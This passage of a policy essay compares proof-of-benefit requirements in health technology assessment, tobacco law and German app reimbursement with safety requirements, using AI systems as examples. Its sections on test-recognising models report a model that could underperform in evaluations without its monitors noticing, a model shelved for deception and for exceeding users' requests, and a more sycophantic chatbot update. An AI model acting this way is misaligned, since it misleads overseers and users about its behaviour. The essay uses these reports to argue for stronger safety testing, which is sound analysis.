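Finally, someone must have a duty to collect the evidence and report it promptly, and a requirement to prove benefit does not by itself create that duty. The FDA began helping to fund a study of rofecoxib with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, in August 2001. An FDA scientist presented the results at a conference in August 2004, five weeks before the drug's withdrawal.

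### Harms too severe to learn from

Even good surveillance detects a harm only after people have suffered it. If the app doubles a 1-in-1,000 risk, 23,500 users will have about 47 injuries, about half of them caused by the app. Medicine often accepts similar harms because the alternative is to withhold useful drugs for years, and because regulators can withdraw a drug once the pattern is clear.

That reasoning doesn't hold if a single failure could kill thousands of people. Millions of helpful conversations would reveal little about whether an AI model would give someone working instructions for releasing a dangerous pathogen. If a hidden fault in control software could shut down a national power grid, a million customers don't provide a million independent tests, because the fault would hit all of them at once.

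Ten years of use without a catastrophe would not be very reassuring either. If each year carries the same independent risk, then by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the annual risk could still be as high as 26%. There may be good reasons to think the risk is far lower, but they would have to come from examining the design or deliberately testing the system under stress. Near misses also provide some warning without casualties, and 4% of the 266 device reports described one. But someone has to look for them, because a near miss does not change the product's measured benefit.

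## Harms outside the study: other people, later versions and behaviour under test

Even a large, long study with a well-chosen outcome covers only the people in it and the version of the product they used. The substitution argument's third premise is that the people the product harms are among those the study measures. Its fourth is that the product in use is the one the study tested and behaves as it did in the test. Both premises are less likely to hold for AI systems than for most drugs.

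### Averages that hide a losing group

Even when a study includes the people a product harms, an average can hide the harm. If 88% of patients gain 0.02 of a QALY each from an AI system and the other 12% lose 0.05 each, the average is still a gain of about 0.012, so the system passes. It would fail only if each harmed patient lost more than seven times what each of the others gained.

The third premise holds in this example and the net benefit is real, but a payer that knew which patients were made worse off could use the system for the other 88% only, which would be better for everyone. Identifying those patients takes a bigger study. The blood pressure app trial needed 385 people per arm, so an equally reliable answer about a group that makes up 12% of patients would take about 3,200 per arm. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a product works equally well for everyone and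 investigators compare ten separate groups, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a product whose results could have looked fine even after such a check. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. This one gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their care would cost. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large health system with the patients' medical records. At any given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

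The algorithm predicted costs well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. But because Black patients had worse access to care, the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. A seller asked to prove that the algorithm predicted costs accurately for each race could honestly have done so.

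Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness. This version reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

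*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, though the manufacturer's own check makes a purely local problem unlikely. It is harder to tell how much harm the algorithm did, because the study shows who qualified for help but not how much healthier the overlooked patients would have been with it. There may be nobody who was worse off than they would have been with no programme at all, but the overlooked patients lost out compared with a programme that chose people by how ill they were. A requirement to prove only that the programme was better than nothing would not have included that second comparison.

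The correction was a better outcome measure, which gives some support to the view that payers should fix benefit requirements instead of adding safety requirements. But researchers first had to look for the problem, which they could do because they had both billing data and medical records for the same patients. The health research foundation NIHCM describes this combination as unique.

### People who never used the product

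The third premise fails when a product harms people outside the study, as antibiotics do when their use spreads resistance. Some AI models raise a similar problem, because the ability that makes them useful to a buyer also makes them dangerous to others. A bank that uses a model to find security flaws in its software can measure the benefit by counting the flaws it fixes. A criminal could use the same ability to attack a hospital, which the bank's study would not cover.

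The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this ability directly. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In the institute's report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

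The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could break into a well-defended company with the version on sale, but they do support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, and GPT-6 Astra was its first model to receive it.

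A buyer's trial would be unlikely to reveal the danger. The bank gets the version with safeguards and uses it on its own software, so it has no reason to find out what the model could do for somebody who got round the safeguards. The danger also tends to rise with the measured benefit. If a new version is twice as good at finding flaws, it improves the bank's results but also becomes more useful to anyone who manages to misuse it.

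Outsiders can gain from the same ability. If the bank fixes a flaw in software that thousands of other companies use, it protects them too, and the total effect on outsiders might well be positive. That is a good argument against banning such models, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to rely on the bank's results, because the study measures neither the gains nor the losses to outsiders.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that because GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and tightened security around its own development work. Evidence that the model saved banks money would not have prompted these precautions. Like the three-hour observation rule for olanzapine injections, they are conditions placed on a useful product because of a safety finding.

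Outsiders may be at risk even before a model has any buyers. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for the computer systems that would run them. A benefit requirement applies only when somebody wants to buy, pay for or adopt the finished product, so it can't govern how a developer trains and tests a model.

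### Tobacco law counts non-users

American tobacco law shows that a test of benefit can take outsiders into account. Under a 2009 law, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This replaces the usual standard of "safe and effective", which a cigarette probably could not meet. The agency must weigh risks and benefits to the whole population, including non-users, and consider how likely existing users are to quit and non-users are to start.

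Sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes make that weighing difficult because they may help adults give up smoking but also appeal to teenagers. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) reports that the FDA refused two companies' applications for flavours including "Iced Pineapple Express". The companies had not given strong enough evidence that these flavours had an added benefit over tobacco-flavoured ones that would outweigh the risks.

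Suppose that a flavour leads S more smokers to switch, each of whom gains b QALYs, and Y more young people to start vaping, each of whom loses c. The flavour's effect on the population is then

Sb − Yc.

A trial among adult smokers can estimate S, and a long one might estimate b. Even a very large trial can't estimate Y, because it enrols no teenagers. For that, the FDA relied on several surveys, which showed that young people were using sweet flavours heavily. It required better evidence about S because it already had reason to think that Y was large.

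The two companies went to court and won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, decided in April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously vacated that judgment. The dispute was mostly about whether the FDA had changed its demands without fair warning, and the justices found that it had not done so in its demands for scientific evidence. They sent back to the Fifth Circuit the question of whether the agency's failure to read the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. They did not decide whether the FDA had correctly weighed the benefits to smokers against the risks to teenagers.

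In May 2026, however, the FDA authorised mango and blueberry e-cigarettes that work only when connected to the phone of a user who has verified their age with government ID, as CBS News' *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA* reports. In the formula, this age lock should reduce Y much more than S. The FDA can withdraw its authorisation if use among young people rises notably.

Decisions under this standard can be open to political pressure because they rest on two uncertain estimates. CBS News cites a report that President Trump pressed the head of the FDA to approve the flavours. The standard also does little good where nobody enforces it, and most American teenagers who vape use products that the FDA never authorised.

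Tobacco law makes the third premise more or less true by requiring a regulator to look for harm to outsiders before a product goes on sale. This check is itself a safety requirement, which the regulator combines with a benefit requirement in one decision. A school district or an insurer could in principle do the same for an AI system, but it would need evidence about people it doesn't serve and a reason to act on their behalf.

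### Products that change after the study

A drug company usually needs its regulator's permission to change a medicine's formula, partly because of cases like the sulfanilamide elixir, but an AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name. In April 2025, ChatGPT users were switched to a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o without choosing it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months later, so a one-year trial of a product built on its newest model could outlast several versions.

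Abilities can change a lot in that time. In April 2026, a model completed an earlier and much weaker AI Security Institute test network for the first time, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into Zero Energy every time.

The model can also stay the same while its settings change. In the Turkish experiment on AI tutoring, both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but only the one without safeguards lowered exam results. A school could adopt the safeguarded tutor because of that result, switch the full answers back on after pupils complained about the hints, and still have the paperwork from the successful trial.

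New uses can cause harm even when the software hasn't changed. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have worked well for planning next year's budget, since it predicted costs accurately. It became unfair when health systems used it to decide who was ill enough to need help. General-purpose chatbots are especially prone to this, because a program that passed a trial as a mathematics tutor will also answer a pupil's questions about self-harm.

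The risk changes again when many buyers depend on one model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If they use unrelated systems, about ten will have a failure in a typical year, and those ten can send patients to their neighbours. If they all use the same model and one bad update would affect every hospital, all 1,000 will fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none will fail in the other years. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases. A trial at a single hospital would also look the same in both cases, because it can't measure how many other hospitals use the same model.

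American device regulation partly addresses the problem of updates. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new review.

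The manufacturer of a program that looks for lung tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a test on 2,000 scans that the program has never seen, and forbid the update if the retrained program finds a smaller share of tumours than before, overall or among women. The manufacturer can then improve the program quickly, and the evidence about the old version remains relevant to the new one.

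Such plans work best for narrow products whose makers control them. A company whose product runs on someone else's general-purpose model may not know what the next version will change, so it can't easily describe the change in advance. The plans also rely heavily on the manufacturer to run the tests properly and respect the results.

Without a regulator, a payer could write a similar condition into its contracts, requiring the seller to repeat the original test on every new version before using it. That would be an improvement, but if the original test measured only benefit, an update that raised the benefit and introduced a new harm would pass, much as the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B test.

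### Models that recognise a test

Even an unchanged product may behave differently after the study ends. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The cars emitted far more on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Some recent models show signs of recognising evaluations, such as writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial.

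Recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it would anyway. If it behaves better, a good result is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency, and that a test catches the tendency 90% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test. Let r be the chance that a dangerous model does recognise the test and behaves well for that reason. A safe model always passes. The chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is then

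0.1 × [r + 0.1(1 − r)] / (0.9 + 0.1 × [r + 0.1(1 − r)]).

If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass cuts the risk from 10% to about 1%. If they recognise it half the time, a pass cuts the risk only to nearly 6%, and if they recognise it nine times out of ten, only to 9%.

Nobody knows the right value of r for current models, and it probably varies a lot from test to test. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence more of ability than of inclination. In other tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But it was also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to know why a model behaved well.

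Studies of benefit have an advantage if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. When a hospital tries out an AI system on its own patients, the trial is real use, so little marks it as a test. A safety test that invents a scenario, such as a chance to steal a password, may look much less natural. The hospital's trial will show how the model handles ordinary work, but it probably won't show what the model does when it could steal a password, because that opportunity may not come up in a year of such work.

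### A model stopped on safety grounds

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These are problems of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

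OpenAI does not seem to have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for lack of usefulness. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. A model that continues without asking permission may finish more tasks, so a buyer who measured completed work might have rated GPT-6.1 Astra more highly because of the behaviour that worried OpenAI.

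A buyer's trial might eventually have caught the problem, since an accounts department would probably notice if the model kept lying about invoices. Nobody outside OpenAI used the finished product, so we can't know whether a buyer would have noticed in time or how much harm the model would have done. OpenAI was also applying its own standard, which it could have relaxed. But it gave up a promising product because of safety tests, whereas in April 2025 it had released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

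### What safety tests can add

One objection is that safety tests have the same weakness as tests of benefit, or a worse one. If models can recognise an evaluation, they can recognise a safety evaluation, and a buyer who insists on one may gain only false confidence. This objection seems right when the test is a short, fixed set of questions.

A failed safety test is still informative, though. Recognising tests may help a dangerous model pass, but it doesn't explain the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests detected it, even if they would have missed a model that was better at hiding it.

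Safety testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a trial with 1,000 conversations, there is less than a 10% chance that this will happen even once. If testers can make the failure 100 times as likely by focusing on risky kinds of conversation, it will almost certainly occur within 1,000 attempts. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had people inside and outside the company try to get round its safeguards, and also ran automated attacks. An ordinary trial of benefit doesn't include such a search, and a seller who wants a good result has an incentive to avoid it.

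Testers can also make evaluations look more like real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they share some of the hospital's difficulty because most real tasks offer little opportunity for serious misconduct.

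Researchers can also examine a model's internals, the numerical activity that produces its answers, for a pattern that appears when the model treats a situation as a test. If suppressing that pattern makes the model behave worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. These methods are still unreliable, and finding no change in behaviour may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong pattern. OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring results underscore the importance of ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

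A buyer usually can't do this work. Developers of closed models rarely let customers examine a model's internals, and a school district doesn't have the time or expertise to search thoroughly for failures. The developer has to do the work itself or give access to an outside body such as the AI Security Institute, and a customer's demand for better test scores gives the developer little reason to do either.

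## How health technology assessment treats harm

Many health payers have specialists who review the evidence, so they are better placed than school districts to ask about harm. Health technology assessment (HTA) is probably the most thorough benefit requirement in wide use, and in many countries the assessors subtract a treatment's harms from its gains. HTA should therefore be the benefit requirement most likely to satisfy the substitution argument's fifth premise, that the body demanding the evidence refuses a product when its harms outweigh its gains.

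### From a stomach bleed to a QALY loss

Suppose a company asks England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to recommend a new arthritis drug. It relieves pain better than the existing drug but causes more stomach bleeds. Analysts build an economic model to estimate what would happen to patients on each drug and what their care would cost.

Assessors begin with the trials. In its 2026 manual for assessing drugs and other treatments, NICE asks for a systematic review of the relevant studies and strongly prefers randomised trials for comparing one treatment with another. If the trials show bleeds in 10 of every 1,000 patients on the new drug and 4 of every 1,000 on the old one, the new drug's extra risk of a bleed is 0.006.

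The analysts then estimate how a bleed affects a patient. NICE prefers a questionnaire called EQ-5D, in which patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. A sample of the public has rated each combination of answers on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If a bleed lowers a patient's quality of life by 0.3 for two months, the patient loses 0.05 of a QALY. If one bleed in 20 is fatal and each death loses 12 QALYs, deaths add an average loss of 0.6, for a total of 0.65 of a QALY per bleed. At £3,000 each for hospital care, the extra bleeds also add £18 to the average cost of treating a patient.

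Write G for the QALYs that a patient gains from better pain relief and C for the drug's extra cost. For each side effect i, let pᵢ be the extra probability, qᵢ the QALYs lost and cᵢ the cost of treating it. If the payer treats λ pounds as worth one QALY, the net health benefit per patient is

B = G − Σpᵢqᵢ − (C + Σpᵢcᵢ)/λ.

The last term is included because the health service could have spent the money on somebody else's treatment. Suppose the pain relief is worth 0.03 of a QALY and the drug costs an extra £650. The bleeds take away about 0.004 of a QALY, and the health service pays about £25,600 for each net QALY gained. NICE asks for results at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, so the drug narrowly fails at the lower value and passes at the higher one. If the analysts had left out the bleeds, the figure would have been about £21,700, and the drug would have passed at both.

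Health technology assessment comes close to what the substitution argument needs, because it quantifies harm and the result can change the decision. In the models reviewed in *Adverse drug events in cost-effectiveness models of pharmacological interventions for diabetes* (Pesonen, Jylhä and Kankaanpää, 2024), analysts multiplied the share of patients who had an event by the loss of quality of life and its duration. If a patient had several events, they added the losses together.

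### Harms with no line in the model

An analysis that leaves out a side effect gives the same result as one that assumes it never happens. Pesonen and colleagues list the reasons analysts gave for omissions: the event was rare, it passed quickly, its impact seemed negligible, or its frequency did not differ significantly between treatments.

A lack of statistical significance is a poor reason to leave a harm out of the analysis. Imagine that the arthritis trials had 1,000 patients in each arm, and that four died of liver failure on the new drug and one on the old. The difference could easily be due to chance, so an analyst might leave liver failure out. But the best estimate is three extra deaths per 1,000 patients. At 12 QALYs per death, the loss would be 0.036 QALYs per patient, which is more than the gain from better pain relief. A careful analyst would include the three deaths with a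 wide margin of uncertainty, and NICE asks for a full account of uncertainty, in numbers if possible.

Harm to people other than patients is harder to include. NICE counts relevant health effects on patients and, where appropriate, on other people (mainly carers). On the cost side, it normally counts only spending by the National Health Service and social services, and excludes lost productivity. If a sleeping pill leaves patients drowsy when they drive the next morning, a model could in principle include injuries to pedestrians they hit. But the modellers would first have to identify that risk, and then estimate the injuries using data from outside the pill's trials.

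Health technology assessment gives less weight to harms that occur later. NICE discounts future health and future costs by 3.5% a year, so an injury in 20 years' time counts about half as much as the same injury today. Future benefits are discounted at the same rate, but the rule still favours products whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. Analysts also need some reason to expect a late injury before they can count it. NICE wants models to cover a period long enough to reflect all important differences between treatments, often a lifetime, so analysts usually extend the trial results into the future. They can project a trend that the trial recorded, but they have no trial data from which to project a harm that hadn't appeared by the time the trial ended.

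The formula also lets savings offset harm. Take an AI system that sorts referrals to specialists, saves £500 per patient and causes an average loss of 0.01 of a QALY through missed urgent cases. At £25,000 per QALY, the savings are worth 0.02 of a QALY, so B is positive and the system passes. NICE's manual allows for this kind of result, and recommends presenting net health benefit when a technology provides less health at lower cost. The reasoning is sound for a health service with a fixed budget, provided the service spends the savings on care that produces that much health. But the patients whose referrals the system sorts are worse off, on average, than before, so a committee that followed the arithmetic would approve a product that is not safe on balance for them. In practice, a committee might well refuse to recommend it.

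### How often harms get into the models

A health technology assessment can review the evidence on harm and still leave harm out of its economic model. In *Are adverse effects incorporated in economic models?*, Craig, McDaid and colleagues (2009) examined 80 British assessments published between 2004 and 2007, each with a systematic review of the clinical evidence and an economic model. Adverse effects appeared in 85% of the reviews but only 54% of the models. Of the 37 models that omitted them, 18 came with a justification, most often a lack of data. The other 19 models, 24% of the total, showed no explicit consideration of adverse effects.

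The two halves of an assessment were also weakly linked. In 14 of the assessments, the reviewers pooled the adverse effects from several studies, but only three of the 80 models used such pooled results, and the modellers had to adjust them in all three. A reviewer could therefore measure a harm thoroughly without affecting the number that the committee saw.

Some omissions may have been harmless. Craig and colleagues did not judge whether any particular model should have included more. They note that 44% of the assessments took their quality-of-life figures from patients who were on treatment. If a drug causes nausea, those patients' answers may already reflect it, in which case counting nausea separately would count it twice. Such figures can capture common side effects that people feel, but not a rare injury that no respondent had.

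Pesonen and colleagues reviewed 242 economic models of diabetes drugs published from 2011 to 2022. Only 26% included more than two side effects. Another 61% included one or two and omitted others that the trials or the drug's official product information had reported, and 13% included none. Where analysts included one or two, they nearly always chose low blood sugar, sometimes with weight gain. Some modellers regard low blood sugar as a complication of diabetes rather than a side effect of treatment. If it is not counted as a side effect, 61% of the models included none.

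Fourteen models of treatments for diabetic eye disease included more than two side effects, such as cataracts and serious infections inside the eye. All 14 counted the cost of treating these side effects, but only six fully counted the resulting loss of quality of life.

These two reviews cover different diseases and use different definitions, so they can't show a trend. But the diabetes models show no sign that practice improved, and later models were, if anything, slightly more likely to omit side effects altogether. Official bodies did better than average, with eight of 11 appraisals by NICE and its Canadian counterpart including more than two side effects. Guidance also varies between countries. *Towards a more transparent HTA process in Poland* reports that NICE wants adverse events to count in both quality of life and costs, whereas Poland's 2016 guidelines didn't clearly recommend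 including the costs of adverse events and covered such events only in a separate safety analysis.

Johns, Andrade and colleagues (2025), who all work for the drug company AstraZeneca, argue in *EU Joint Clinical Assessment* that safety data rarely change a model's result, particularly for cancer drugs. They reason that severe side effects tend to end quickly or make the patient stop treatment, and that treating them costs little compared with the rest of the patient's care. Their employer would benefit from lighter demands for safety data, but the argument is plausible for the drugs they have in mind. Regulators had already screened those drugs, however, so the argument is little guide to what would happen if assessors received unscreened products.

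### Germany's six ratings

Germany assesses new drugs without requiring a QALY model. Since 2011, a company launching a new drug has had to give the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) evidence comparing the drug with a standard treatment. As *Inconsistent approaches of the G-BA regarding acceptance of primary study endpoints* explains, the committee then gives the drug one of six ratings: major, considerable, minor or unquantifiable added benefit, no added benefit, or less benefit than the treatment it would replace. The company and the insurers negotiate a price based mainly on this rating.

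German rules count a reduction in side effects as a benefit, so a drug that works as well as the old one but causes fewer severe reactions can earn a better rating. An increase in severe reactions can lower the rating. Assessors present deaths, illness, quality of life and side effects separately before reaching an overall judgment, so readers can see harms that a QALY total would have hidden.

A drug that does more harm than its comparator can still receive a mild rating. The G-BA (2021) compared niraparib, an ovarian cancer drug, with a similar drug called olaparib. It found no relevant difference in deaths, but more severe adverse events with niraparib. It had no usable data on illness or quality of life. The committee concluded that an added benefit was "not proven", as it would have for a drug that was simply no better. That may have been reasonable, since niraparib might have had advantages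 in the two categories without data. But the only clear difference in the summary was a harm, which the headline rating did not reflect.

Harms to a minority of patients have even less influence. *Shaping a suitable EU HTA dossier template* analysed how the committee used the evidence companies must submit. A statistically significant difference in a single adverse event sometimes supported a decision, but safety analyses within subgroups, such as older patients or women, never counted in the final decision on added benefit. The risk of false alarms is a good reason to treat subgroup analyses with caution, but a drug that is safe on average and dangerous for one group would probably be rated on its average safety.

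Even the lowest rating does not take a drug off the market. KVN, the association of doctors who treat publicly insured patients in Lower Saxony, advises its members that they may prescribe a drug with no added benefit, since it is authorised, as long as they choose the most economical of the equivalent options. It tells them to avoid prescribing drugs with less benefit than the standard treatment where possible.

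Companies often withdraw poorly rated drugs because the price they can get is too low. *"Market withdrawals" of medicines in Germany after AMNOG* reports that 22 of the 139 drugs that the committee evaluated between January 2011 and June 2016 left the German market. Of those 22, 21 had been rated as having no added benefit, compared with 43% of all appraisals. Like Norway's need clause, these withdrawals expose patients to fewer new drugs and so to fewer undiscovered dangers. According to the paper, however, the law's purpose was to control prices. The commercial pressure to leave is the same for any drug with no advantage, whether it is safe or dangerous.

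### German apps on prescription

Germany also pays for health apps (DiGA) that doctors prescribe for conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity. A company applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which has three months to examine the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of a "positive effect on care". Of existing systems, this is the closest to a benefit requirement for health software in general.

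Germany's rules for health apps that insurers pay for include a safety requirement, but BfArM does not normally check that apps meet it. The regulation, published by the German justice ministry, accepts an app's CE mark as proof, in principle, that the app is safe and works properly. The mark is the sign that a product meets European Union rules. BfArM may carry out further checks if it has good reason. For most medical devices, one of Europe's private certification bodies has to agree before the maker can apply the mark, but makers of devices in the lowest risk class can generally declare compliance themselves. An insurer that pays for an app in that class may therefore be relying on the maker's own declaration.

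The positive effect can be a medical benefit, such as better health or a longer life, or an improvement in how care works for patients. The 2020 draft of the regulation listed nine such improvements in care, including patient safety, better access to care and better knowledge about health, according to the German science news service idw. So a company can choose to prove either that its app makes patients safer or that it helps them understand their illness better.

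According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, BfArM listed 74 apps between 2020 and the end of 2025, and only 14 of them (19%) had proof of benefit when they joined. The other 60 joined on a trial basis, which gives a company 12 months, or at most 24, to produce the proof while insurers pay. Of those 60, 34 later gained a permanent listing, a fifth of them for a narrower use. BfArM removed 16, and the other 10 were still on trial. That left 58 apps on the list, 48 of them permanently.

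Of the 50 apps whose trial listing had ended, 32% failed to show a benefit. The requirement does screen out apps, and those that pass have better evidence behind them than most AI products. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), published by the makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, cites an analysis which found that the makers of every permanently listed app had submitted randomised trials. An app that made its users' depression worse would probably have failed such a trial.

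The removals are weak evidence about safety, however, because the insurers attribute all 16 to a failure to prove benefit, which doesn't show whether the apps were harmless or dangerous. BVMed, a trade association for device makers, also disputes what the removals show about benefit. It calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests that partly opaque or very demanding requirements may have contributed. People used the 16 apps, and insurers paid for them, before anyone knew whether they worked. GKV-Spitzenverband adds that some apps stayed on trial beyond 24 months, in some cases because of lawsuits, and that a few returned to the list after removal. It has an interest in lower prices and wants the government to abolish trial listings.

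German law requires more proof of benefit where the risk is greater. The maker of an app in device class IIb, a higher risk class that German insurers have covered only since a 2024 law, must prove the app's benefit before it is listed at all. This rule is sensible, and it makes the benefit requirement depend on a judgment of safety made under device law, which sets the class. According to BIOPRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026), the regulation also applies to changes to listed apps. This gives insurers some protection against a maker who proves the benefit of one version and then supplies another.

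Insurers and app makers must now also link part of the price to results. Under a 2025 draft rule, makers would regularly report how long and how often people use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health, starting in April 2027. Self-rated health could reveal some harms if many users got worse, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the app was responsible. The data the insurers describe do not include reports of injuries. Device law separately requires makers to report serious incidents to a device regulator.

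### Who has already decided that the product is safe

The European Union began joint clinical assessments in January 2025 so that each country would not have to review the same evidence from scratch. Assessors from the member states compare a new drug with existing treatments, while the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, separately decides whether to recommend it for sale. Johns and colleagues report that the joint assessments require safety data well beyond what most national payers ask for, including analyses of the whole population and of groups within it.

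But the joint assessors can't refuse a drug, judge whether its benefit is worth having, rank one outcome above another or consider costs. They leave all of that to each country. The new system could give payers better evidence about harm than they had before, but it makes no decision on harm, and a country is free to give the safety results little attention. Johns and colleagues recommend roughly that. They would include side effects in economic models sparingly, and directly consider those that the EMA has singled out. A payer that followed this advice would rely on the regulator to find harms as well as rule on them.

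NICE has separate evidence standards for digital tools, including those that use AI. They require stronger evidence for a tool that diagnoses or treats patients than for one that helps run a service. A health service can use them to judge whether a tool is worth buying, but a tool that counts as a medical device must also meet the regulator's requirements.

HTA bodies depend on regulators for evidence as well as for screening. They have no laboratories or factory inspectors and seldom run trials. Most of what they know about a drug's dangers comes from studies that regulators required companies to run. For example, a model of long-acting olanzapine could include the cost of nurses' time for the three hours of observation after each injection, but only because the FDA had already determined that patients needed monitoring.

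If a payer could no longer rely on a regulator, it could set its own safety requirement by hiring toxicologists, demanding the full trial records and refusing products until it had seen the records.

### Rofecoxib, Alzheimer's antibodies and heart devices

Rofecoxib, which NICE recommended for some patients before its withdrawal, shows how an assessment can count a drug's benefit and miss its harm. Analysts know how to value the reduction in stomach complications that the VIGOR trial found. The trial also found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, but an analyst who believed that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, rather than that rofecoxib had caused them, would have had no reason to count any against rofecoxib.

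One such case shows that a product can pass a good assessment and still do serious harm. Regulators in Europe and the United States had approved rofecoxib too, so the case doesn't show that assessors are worse than regulators at spotting danger. It does suggest that the two reviews are not independent. Assessors and regulators looked at largely the same trials, so when those trials were misleading, the second review added little protection.

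Payers have sometimes been stricter than regulators. In 2022 Medicare limited its payments for Alzheimer's antibodies that clear a protein called amyloid from the brain. The FDA had approved the first of them, aducanumab, in 2021 because it reduced amyloid, a surrogate outcome. Experts still disagreed about whether it slowed patients' decline. Medicare agreed to pay for antibodies approved on the basis of a surrogate outcome only when patients took them in a randomised trial. It would accept less demanding studies for antibodies with direct evidence of a benefit to patients.

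These antibodies can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, so Medicare's demand for proof of benefit also kept many patients away from a known danger. This is good evidence that a benefit requirement can reduce harm, but poor evidence that it can discover harm, because the trials submitted to the FDA had already revealed the swelling and bleeding. Medicare gave more weight than the FDA had to doubts about the benefit.

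Austria's reviews of heart devices, by contrast, often started before anyone had good evidence. From 2008 the health ministry commissioned an HTA institute in Vienna to review new hospital treatments before adding them to the list that hospitals could charge for. Wild and colleagues, who worked there, found that applications usually arrived one to three years after a device got its CE mark. In 2008, when the institute first reviewed heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, it had ten studies without comparison groups, each with 8 to 86 patients. It repeated the review in each of the next three years, and by 2011 it could include a randomised trial of 358 patients.

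Four of the 27 devices in the reviews had setbacks in American trials or applications. Medtronic's Symplicity, which treats high blood pressure by damaging nerves near the kidneys, had a CE mark from 2008 but failed to lower blood pressure enough in a 535-patient American trial reported in 2014. The makers of Cotavance, a drug-coated balloon for opening arteries, suspended their American application because the drug did not stick to the balloon properly. Doctors stopped enrolling patients in a trial of Ventana, an implant for bulging arteries, when more patients than expected needed another operation. In 2009, the FDA turned down Watchman, which seals off part of the heart to prevent strokes.

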